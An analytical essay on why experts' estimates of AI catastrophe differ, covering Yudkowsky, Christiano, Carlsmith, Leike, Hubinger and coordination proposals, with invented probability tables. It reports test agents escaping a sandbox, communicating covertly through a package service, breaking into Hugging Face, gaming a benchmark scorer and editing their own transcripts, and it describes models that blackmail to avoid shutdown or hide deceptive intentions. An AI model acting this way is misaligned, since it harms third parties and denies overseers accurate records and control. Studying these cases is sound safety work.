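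The classical proponents claim only that the gap exists by default. Soares says alignment fails to generalize "by default" and in the absence of technical solutions. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he thinks the technical problem is extraordinarily difficult, and he compares the problem to other scientific fields that people have mastered. In 2022 he was pessimistic because he thought almost nobody was working on the hardest parts. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

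Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah touched on the same distinction in their November 2021 correspondence. Shah had summarised Yudkowsky as expecting catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain the goals of AI systems' plans. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out other solutions and asked Shah to write that we should expect catastrophe "by default".

Shah's own view comes closer to denying the gap. He agreed that powerful planning directed at a bad goal would be dangerous, but thought it "non-trivially probable" that AI systems would end up with good enough goals "without putting in much alignment effort". That phrase could mean 10 percent or 60 percent, so it is unclear how strongly he doubted that the gap exists. He also gave two reasons for optimism that are compatible with a gap: partial safety measures might work until AI is powerful enough to end the danger, and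 people might coordinate to avoid the riskiest projects.

Pope rejects the premise more clearly, since he expects alignment to generalize "pretty well" across sudden jumps in ability. He still expects some conflicts between new capabilities and old alignment techniques, but thinks ordinary engineering could resolve them. He worries more about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because this could gradually move their values away from human ones.

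These texts and the divided DeepMind poll are evidence that alignment researchers disagree about the gap. The texts don't show that mainstream scientists such as Hinton and Bengio reject the idea of such a gap. Hinton's hope that enough capable people will find a solution fits better with a gap that work can close. Chen and colleagues' results also fit that view, at least for faults that people can measure.

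The two kinds of doubt can produce the same probability of an unclosed gap:

P(gap remains) = P(gap by default) × (1 − P(work closes it in time))

| Invented example | Gap by default | Work closes it in time | Gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the gap | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Accepts the gap, expects a solution | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| Accepts the gap, expects no solution | 90% | 10% | 81% |

The people in the last two rows agree about premise 4, although one is more than four times as worried as the other. A race between companies could leave much less time for research. If that halved both people's estimates of the chance that research closes the gap, the probability that the gap remains would rise from 18 to 19 percent for the person who doubts there is a gap, and from 18 to 54 percent for the person who was counting on a solution.

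## Whether there is only one critical try

If the generalization gap is real and research can close it, the research must still succeed in time. Whether it does depends partly on how many failures people can survive and study along the way.

### What Yudkowsky claims and what Christiano denies

Point 3 of *AGI Ruin* is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try at running an AI system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. An unaligned system at that level would kill everybody on Earth, so nobody could try again. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. Another is a system that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

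Yudkowsky says in the same point that people can "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems whose failures won't kill them, but that they can no longer learn from the worst errors once they run more powerful systems. If people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, he thinks they would find out within a century which ideas work. He attributes most of the danger to not having those retries.

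Christiano accepts this claim, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he says Yudkowsky often confuses it with the stronger claim that people can learn nothing beforehand. Point 3 doesn't make the stronger claim. Points 10 to 13 come closer, but they don't go that far either. In them, Yudkowsky argues that many problems won't appear in weak systems, and that others may return after a first fix. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If such deception is typical in how early it appears, about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after deception does. Developers could try to provoke these later problems early, but they would have to predict all of them, produce them, and find solutions that still work in much more powerful systems.

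Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of any other problems, but solving it would let them study the rest. This is a good answer as long as researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, a deceptive system could also mislead them in every later test.

He also doubts that powerful systems will appear without warning. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and this training selects against any system that hides its abilities. So people should see a system do something slightly less impressive before anyone has one that can build molecular machines. He lists several things researchers can already work on, including toy models of alignment failures and standards nobody can yet meet for understanding a network's internal workings.

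### A near-truism and a disputed claim

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, whatever causes it. Sipping from a bottle of water that might contain deadly poison is also a critical try, on a small scale, but it isn't worrying because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by first learning what they needed in safer conditions that were similar enough.

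The claim that there is only one critical try is therefore close to a truism. To conclude that failure is likely, we need the further claim that people can't learn enough from safer situations.

Carlsmith places the critical try at the point where AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

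- Unilateral: a single AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents.
- Coordination: a group of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation: humans would lose control if many AI agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating. A war, for example, could give many of them the same opportunity at once.
- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if they sought power separately over a longer period.

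Carlsmith wants people to prevent any single agent from gaining a unilateral advantage, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. This would probably mean using other AI agents for defence, and those agents might then be able to take over as a group. People could try to stop them from communicating, but he thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent agents. Uncoordinated attempts to gain power within a short period are even harder to rule out, because they need no communication beforehand. If the attempts were months apart, people would have more time to stop one before the next began.

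On this analysis, the number of critical tries depends partly on how people arrange the world. They might avoid one kind of critical try altogether and face several of another. Carlsmith also warns that they may not know when a critical try is happening.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published a long reply to his critics about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). Many of his examples come from engineering, including the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA built so that engineers could correct its software by radio. In 1982 an update for its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. NASA never regained contact.

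NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked through a valve and built up during eleven months without gravity. Engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier missions and could test equipment on the ground. Yudkowsky agrees that all this helped. It still wasn't enough, because the tests could not fully reproduce the flight.

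Yudkowsky concludes that a project can include many small errors that people survive and correct and still have only one chance overall. He also concludes that people can learn a great deal beforehand without learning enough. With AI, every safe experiment has to use a system too weak to defeat humanity, which he compares to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion.

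This comparison identifies a serious difficulty, because the safe experiment differs from the dangerous case in the way that matters most. The space probes are weaker evidence. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the bad update, even though its engineers could never fully test it under Martian conditions. Successes are as easy to collect as failures, and neither would show how much people can learn about strong AI systems from experiments on weak ones.

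Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He agrees that there will be critical tries, but he expects preparation with weaker systems to lower the probability of catastrophe substantially. Researchers can study how those systems fail and use them to do alignment research, while others strengthen the world's defences. He thinks the disagreement is about how useful this preparation will be, and that the essay does little to settle it.

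### Five systems in succession

Marks describes the danger as a finite series of rounds. At each level of ability there is some probability of a catastrophe that nobody can undo, and the series ends either with a catastrophe or with AI systems that can safely manage what comes next. This description can be turned into a calculation. For each system, let f be the probability that its alignment fails, given that there has been no catastrophe so far, and let s be the share of such failures that are fatal. With five systems,

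P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − f₁s₁) × (1 − f₂s₂) × … × (1 − f₅s₅)

All the inputs below are invented. Suppose that five successive systems fail with probabilities of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent. If every failure is fatal, the total risk is

1 − (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 × 0.96875) = 1 − 0.298 = 0.702

or about 70 percent. If one failure in ten is fatal and people correct the rest, each system's contribution shrinks to a tenth and the total becomes

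1 − (0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × 0.99375 × 0.996875) = 1 − 0.906 = 0.094

or about 9 percent. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how often alignment fails and still give estimates on opposite sides of the gap, one near the bottom of Hinton's range and the other well above 50 percent. The odds differ by a factor of about 23, which is 4.5 of the 6.75 doublings between 15 and 95 percent.

The falling failure rates need a justification, however. If every failure is fatal, nobody can learn from one, so the improvement has to come from theory, experiments on systems too weak to count among the five, or systems that worked. Someone who doubts that these are enough might keep the failure rate at 50 percent throughout. The total risk is then 97 percent if every failure is fatal (1 − 0.5⁵) and 23 percent if one in ten is (1 − 0.95⁵). With ten systems instead of five, the 23 percent rises to 40,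 so surviving most failures helps much less in the long run if people learn nothing from them.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the same share of failures is fatal for every system. A weak system can hardly kill everyone, while a misaligned system that is able to take over might do so every time. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the fatal share is 0 percent for the first system, then 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent for the next four.

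| How often the five systems fail | Every failure fatal | One failure in ten fatal | Fatal share rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate halves each time, from 50% to 3.125% | 70% | 9% | 8% |
| Rate stays at 50% | 97% | 23% | 65% |
| Rate halves until the fourth system, then returns to 50% | 85% | 14% | 52% |

In the last column, the fifth system is the first critical try, in the sense that its failure is always fatal. The total risk is still only 8 percent if the failure rate keeps halving. This is roughly Christiano's view of the problem, although he gives no such figures. The bottom row, where methods that worked on weak systems stop working on the critical one, is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. If the fifth system had a 95 percent chance of failing instead of 50, the total in that column would also be 95 percent, however well the first four had gone.

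A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave some figures of his own in reply to Yudkowsky. If people had to succeed on only one critical try, and the usual optimism about their own projects were the only other problem, he would put their chance of success at about two thirds. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. Two independent tries with a one-third chance of failure already give

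1 − (2/3)² ≈ 0.56

He then accounts for secrecy, competition and how poorly people understand AI systems, and estimates an 80 or 90 percent chance of failure if companies follow their current plans. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on good rules. So even among people who expect critical tries, the high figures can depend on how companies behave.

The same commenter suggests two ways to reduce the danger. Tests that the AI system can't distinguish from actual use would make the critical try less of a first try. Monitoring and several layers of protection would make it less critical, because people could contain a failure. In the formula, better tests can lower f and better containment lowers s. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar strategy for early AGI. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter,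 and argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment itself. Yudkowsky's Viking example is a warning about this strategy, because a failure can also disable the safeguard.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks to measure how well they could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products for the test because the agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

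The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that was only supposed to download and install software packages. They used it to reach the internet and to communicate with each other by writing files to it, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files there. By 10 July one of them had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. They ran code on several of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded private source code.

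The agents were trying to do well on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research. According to TechCentral.ie, it described several projects to trick the benchmark's automated scorer. A security specialist at the company Huntress blamed roughly 200 impossible tasks that researchers had set, and said the agents got around the constraints when they should have failed gracefully.

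The failure was recoverable, but OpenAI was slow to recognise it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models under test were using a software vulnerability to reach the open internet, Metz and Stone write. The agents also used Artifactory so heavily that it suffered an outage. OpenAI investigated and locked the service down, but did not yet understand the full scale of what the agents were doing. In a separate test, another internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator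 credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment.

OpenAI's technical report sets out a four-part plan covering security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The company promised to isolate its sandboxes better, restrict internet access and spend more computing power on monitoring the reasoning that models write as they work. Its staff are also supposed to escalate alerts faster and pause certain activities when they cannot quickly explain an alert.

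Christiano's side can cite the incident as a failure from which people learned a lot. Agents coordinated, evaded controls and cheated while they were far too weak to take over the world, so researchers could study real examples of these behaviors. Some existing safeguards also seem to work on these models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the commercial ChatGPT's instructions and software. An automatic review system, tested afterwards on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

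Yudkowsky's side can point out that similar behaviour returned on a larger scale after OpenAI first noticed it. TechCentral.ie reports that the agents also found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. People need accurate records to learn from a failure, so this resembles the Viking error, in which the fault damaged the means of correction. Carlsmith suggested that denying AI agents private channels might keep them from coordinating, but these agents built their own channel, the message board, out of a package service.

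Both sides expected failures of systems this weak to be survivable, so everyone's survival does little to decide between them or to show what share of failures would be fatal among much stronger systems. The incident is better evidence about the failure rate, because Christiano's optimism depends on people learning from one failure in time to prevent the next, which didn't happen at OpenAI between May and July.

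But during those weeks OpenAI had missed how serious the behaviour was, and had not seriously tried and failed to correct it. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of how carefully the company was watching than of how hard the fault is to fix.

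## Tractability and coordination as the rival explanation

OpenAI's delay resulted from human failures as well as technical ones. The rival explanation is that most of the gap in catastrophe probabilities comes from how hopeful each group is that people can solve the problem and coordinate.

This explanation has to meet the same standard as the first one. The scientists must say that they have these hopes, and the hopes must be strong enough to bring a probability near 95 percent down to 10 or 20 percent.

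### Too hard for the time available

In an April 2021 report, Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. Soares gave a rough figure of 77 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), and Carlsmith replied point by point.

Soares expects alignment to take longer than the time between the first team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he doesn't expect it to be "a feat of herculean difficulty". He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code won't have bugs. Most of his estimated chance of survival comes from the possibility that people will have more time than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

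He thinks only a huge coordinated effort could lengthen that interval much, and that our civilization seems incapable of organizing one. He expects the final period to resemble the absurdity of *Catch-22* more than the dutifulness of *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his examples, an AI system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Critics warn that this removes only the visible signs, but the company goes ahead. In another, a team deploys a clearly unsafe system because a government already has a copy and will probably use it even more recklessly.

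Carlsmith thinks researchers will have more time, by default years, to learn about the real problem from sufficiently capable systems, with increasingly useful help from AI tools. He also thinks developers would extend a system's role gradually, learn what goes wrong and take some of its powers away again, so he considers the image of a single "big red deploy button" misleading.

Only part of this disagreement is about coordination. Carlsmith's years of useful work come mainly from gradual progress in AI, which requires no negotiation. He also expects regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology to delay deployment. For example, he doubts the military would put its first advanced AI system in charge of nuclear weapons. He attributes these delays to ordinary friction rather than widespread concern about alignment.

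### Would society learn from a warning shot?

Soares expects society to waste its warning shots. His example is the coronavirus, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that it would not lead governments to stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, or to build permanent capacity for making vaccines quickly. He thinks gain-of-function research has dubious benefits and only a handful of academics defending it. AI has visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it, so he expects it to be much harder to restrain.

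Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but pointed to the reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, nuclear accidents that did far less damage than the pandemic. People are often suspicious of strange new technology, and their overreactions could make AI safer. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control. He thought this could lead to research bans and even to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres.

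The nuclear accidents show that a frightening event can hold back a well-funded industry, but they are weaker evidence that one could hold back an international race. A country that gives up nuclear reactors can burn gas instead and loses little if its neighbours keep theirs, whereas giving up advanced AI requires trusting rivals to do the same.

Soares conceded that Carlsmith's imagined disaster might change people's minds. He doubted it would happen, because he thinks few AI systems will be able to do trillions of dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If abilities rise quickly, developers could pass through the range between the two in a weekend. So even this dispute about society's competence depends partly on the technical question of how suddenly AI systems become dangerous.

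Carlsmith thought he differed from Soares because he gives more weight to favourable possibilities on many questions at once, including the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress, the ease of taking over, society's competence and people's ability to correct mistakes. That supports neither explanation alone. One reader of the exchange thought the difficulty of getting a system to generalize as intended was perhaps the main source of disagreement about risk, while another thought optimism about global coordination, and about specifying the right goals, mattered much more.

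### Asking about research separately

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tried to separate some of these concerns in a May 2021 survey, published as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them (about 38 percent) answered. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI.

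Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first concerned losses resulting from too little technical safety research, and the second losses resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. To make "too little" concrete, Bensinger described an enormous effort, such as ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of their brains, working on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives.

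The mean answers were about 30 percent for the question about research and about 40 percent for the question about deployers' intentions. The medians were 20 and 30 percent. In a later discussion, Bensinger broke down the answers to the second question by employer:

| Respondents | Mean, deployers' intentions | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 | about 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | about 21% | 26% |
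| All stated employers except MIRI | about 28% | 26% |
| No employer stated | about 45% | 35% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and nobody named DeepMind, so the figures for single organizations rest on a few people each. But the table shows the gap even among people who work on the same problem, so unfamiliarity with AI risk cannot explain all of it.

A high answer to the question about research implies that an enormous research effort would have made the future much better. One respondent answered 98 percent to that question and 96 percent to the other. Taken literally, these answers mean that the respondent was almost certain of disaster but thought enough work would probably prevent it, much as Soares does.

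Other respondents thought research alone would not be enough. One answered 20 percent for too little research and 90 percent for systems not doing what their deployers intended, explaining that technical research was necessary but many other things also needed a major effort. Another answered 20 and 50 percent because work on deployment seemed really important and did not count as technical research. A third worried that the people who build AGI might ignore what the research recommends.

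The survey still doesn't fully separate the effect of coordination from that of research. As one respondent noticed, a civilization that paused everything for such a research project would already be willing to give up speed and profit, and that willingness could remove most of the risk. The imagined research effort therefore includes a great deal of coordination. The two questions also overlap, and a few people gave a higher answer to the one about research, so subtracting one answer from the other doesn't give the share of risk that research can't fix.

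### Leike and Hubinger on whether alignment is solvable

Researchers now have far more evidence about tractability than Bensinger's respondents had. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, explains why he is more optimistic than ever. Early 2025 had made him nervous because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people. Most were also willing to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down.

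Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model being tested into bad behaviour and another judges the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were considerably better aligned than those it released in May. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. Anthropic added some training examples that addressed blackmail and similar behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

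A model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. Removing the data made the model less aware of tests and less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement. An obvious weakness of this evidence is that Anthropic is judging its own products with an audit that Leike himself calls very imperfect.

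Leike hopes to avoid aligning a superintelligence directly. He thinks people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still understand its work, and the system could then work out how to align its successors. Chen and colleagues later got AI agents to repair ten measurable faults, which fits this plan.

Some research tasks can't be scored reliably, and Leike admits that his team made little progress on these in 2025 and doesn't know why. He thinks developers can work around such tasks. A reader of his essay raised the good objection that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Research also requires small judgments throughout, so people can't check only a few steps.

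Hubinger works at the same company and also thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) he argues that this is little evidence about the hard part of alignment. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial problems, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. If developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect, he would put the problem at or below the steam engine and wouldn't expect them to fail. But he thinks the actual problem may well be as hard as Apollo.

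One reason is that people can still check what today's models do. Once a system's actions are too complex for anyone to understand, developers will have no correct answer to compare them with. Another reason is that the misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such intentions better.

Hubinger is most concerned about training AI systems to pursue long projects in the real world, such as running a profitable business. Money and influence help with such projects, so training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent would then have a reason to pretend to be aligned during training to protect those goals. This is close to the classical argument, but at the beginning of 2024 he gave it only a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic.

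He gave a 10 to 15 percent chance to a second danger, that training would accidentally select a misaligned character from those a model has learned to imitate. For a third, that learning to predict text would itself make a model misaligned, he has lowered his estimate from between 5 and 10 percent to between 1 and 5. If the three dangers were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem would lie between

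1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.29

and

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.39

Hubinger doesn't give this total. Shared causes would make it lower, while failures to supervise smarter systems could make it higher. The total is far above the typical survey answer but well below 95 percent, even though Hubinger accepts the main classical mechanism. In the terms used earlier for the DeepMind poll, he accepts the argument but not its severity.

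Leike and Hubinger disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" and that superhuman systems pose an unsolved problem. Hubinger, like Leike, wants AI systems to do most of the research eventually, but thinks people must work on the hard parts in the meantime. Both worry that a rapid acceleration of AI research could leave too little time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a post from March 2026, similarly describes models as becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

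### When optimism about alignment lowers an estimate

Some researchers are much more optimistic than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he considers current strategies sufficient. He thinks people can fail many times and learn from it, since no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress.

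Dalrymple's change of mind is unusually informative because we have his estimates from before and after he saw new evidence. His odds of catastrophe fell by a factor of between 7.7 and 19, depending on which points in his ranges we compare. That is about 2.9 to 4.2 doublings, compared with 6.75 between Hinton's 15 percent and Soares's 95 percent. Views about alignment can therefore account for a large part of a gap like this one.

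But his reason doesn't fit the rival explanation well, because his estimate is low even without any future work. He seems to have concluded that models trained with existing methods are already better aligned than he expected. That is closer to doubting the generalization gap, although one could also call it a success of past alignment work.

Russell fits the rival explanation better on tractability. In December 2025 he said that safe, aligned AI is possible, but that people won't get it without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to meet the standards for nuclear reactors. He is optimistic about the technical problem but pessimistic about what companies will do voluntarily. Hinton similarly hopes for a solution but doubts that cooperation will come in time.

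Yudkowsky and Soares expect a solution to alignment to come too late on the present course, and they call for an international halt. A halt would lower the risk even if researchers learned nothing during it, because nobody would be building a superintelligence. Under a slowdown, development continues, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it well. Someone could therefore support a halt while holding almost any view of how hard alignment is.

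### How much coordination changes one forecaster's estimate

Few people give the conditional estimates that would isolate the effect of coordination. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came close to giving them in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026).

His group, the AI Futures Project, had just published *AI 2040*, a proposal for a slowdown. In its scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree to forbid rapid acceleration driven by AI systems that do AI research. Companies publish how they train their models, and firms in several countries can catch up. If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since it began, so that nobody can use that power to race even faster.

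Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent if this plan is carried out. Under current race conditions, he thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not. If "more likely than not" means just over 50 percent, the plan would lower the odds by a factor of about 5.7, or 2.5 doublings. If it means 70 percent, the factor would be about 13, or 3.7 doublings. These figures are rough because "total catastrophe" and "losing control" may not be the same event.

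According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try".

Coordination can therefore make a great difference to the conditional estimates of people who think this way. It makes much less difference to their overall estimates if they consider it unlikely. Kokotajlo's group gives a plan like theirs only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Let d be the probability of a deal and r the risk without one. Then

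P(catastrophe) = d × 0.15 + (1 − d) × r

If r is 50 percent, the overall probability of catastrophe is 48 percent with a 5 percent chance of a deal and 43 percent with a 20 percent chance. The chance of a deal would have to be about 86 percent to bring the overall probability down to 20 percent, the top of Hinton's usual range. Nothing in Hinton's or Russell's remarks suggests that much confidence in governments. However, 43 and 48 percent are not far below Hinton's own estimate of more than 50 percent.

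The calculation treats every future without a deal as equally dangerous, which is too simple. Governments could regulate companies without a treaty, or a leading company could slow down on its own. If such measures made futures without a deal safer, the total risk would be lower, and a person would need less confidence in a deal to reach 20 percent.

Soares's 95 percent assumes that current trends continue, so it should be compared with the risk Kokotajlo expects in a race rather than with his overall estimate. If Kokotajlo put that risk at 60 percent, their odds would still differ by a factor of nearly 13. Neither is counting on a treaty in that case, so different hopes for a treaty can't explain the remaining difference.

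How much a treaty helps depends on how tractable alignment is. Here are estimates from three invented people. Each gives one probability that researchers solve alignment during a race and another that they solve it during a long slowdown. In these examples, any failure to solve it is catastrophic.

| View of alignment | Solved in a race | Solved in a slowdown | Risk if a slowdown has a 10% chance | Risk if a slowdown has an 80% chance |
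|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly solved already | 85% | 95% | 14% | 7% |
| Mostly needs time | 30% | 85% | 65% | 26% |
| Very hard even with time | 3% | 20% | 95% | 83% |

Greater confidence in a slowdown lowers the second person's estimate by about 39 percentage points, but the first person's by only 7 and the third's by 12. When all three give a slowdown the same 10 percent chance, their estimates range from 14 to 95 percent because they disagree about alignment. Coordination matters most to people who think researchers mainly lack time.

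Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, partly because a capable system could hide its misalignment until it was too late to correct. He also expects that researchers will have to stop and start again several times. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the work. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years.

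### Evidence of coordination in 2026

In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the call for a "verified slowdown". Verification may be one of the easier parts of the plan. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, according to 80,000 Hours. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China.

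These arguments support the possibility of coordination but are less useful for judging whether it will happen. The people who make them still consider their own plan unlikely, and *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction.

An essay from OpenAI is a different kind of evidence because it comes from a company that stands to lose from slowing down. It calls for "extreme caution" and warns that AI may soon drive its own development. The company promises to hold off on further scaling unilaterally "as needed", and the essay then turns to broader interventions.

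Someone hopeful about coordination can fairly cite the promise as evidence that companies won't always deny the danger. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell when OpenAI had to keep the promise. Under its current wording, OpenAI decides when withholding is needed, and that decision will be hardest when a competitor is close behind.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft notes on what a company could achieve by slowing down alone. The notes assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and will accept large sacrifices, such as pausing for several months. It would use most of its lead to make its systems safe enough to hand the research over to them. Even so, the notes describe an AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan. The probability could still be below 50 percent if there are more than two possible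 outcomes. The notes also predict that companies will behave much less reasonably than this.

If Kokotajlo is right that alignment will probably take more than a year, a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months can't gain enough time by pausing alone. If Leike is right that developers only need a trustworthy, roughly human-level researcher and are already close to having one, a few months could be very valuable. People who disagree about tractability will therefore disagree about how much a voluntary pause would help.

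Soares's prediction about warning shots is harder to check. The Hugging Face break-in was a real loss of control, but it did far less damage than the trillions of dollars that he and Carlsmith were discussing. OpenAI's plans for better isolation and monitoring show that a company can respond to a small failure. A pessimist can reply that such repairs let the company continue developing more capable systems and are a much smaller sacrifice than a slowdown. Testing whether society responds better than Soares expected would require seeing whether governments and competing companies accept limits that make them fall behind in the race.

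## Calculating how much each premise contributes

Soares and Carlsmith each put a probability on every step of the same argument, so we can calculate how much each step contributes to the difference between their overall estimates. Carlsmith (2021) set out the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and arrived at about 5 percent for a catastrophe by 2070, while Soares arrived at about 69 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of about 41, compared with 108 between Hinton's 15 percent and Soares's later estimate of 95 percent.

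### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

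1. Timelines, 65 percent. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. Carlsmith relies here on forecasts by Open Philanthropy, where he worked, and on expert opinion. He invites readers to use their own number.
2. Incentives, 80 percent. There are strong incentives to build them, because planning helps with many tasks. Most of the other 20 percent is for a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead.
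3. Alignment difficulty, 40 percent. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith thinks full alignment would be very hard. But developers only need systems that behave well in the situations they actually meet, and he expects testing to reveal many problems in advance.
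4. High-impact failures, 65 percent. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He is pessimistic about international coordination, but he expects warning shots before failures this large.
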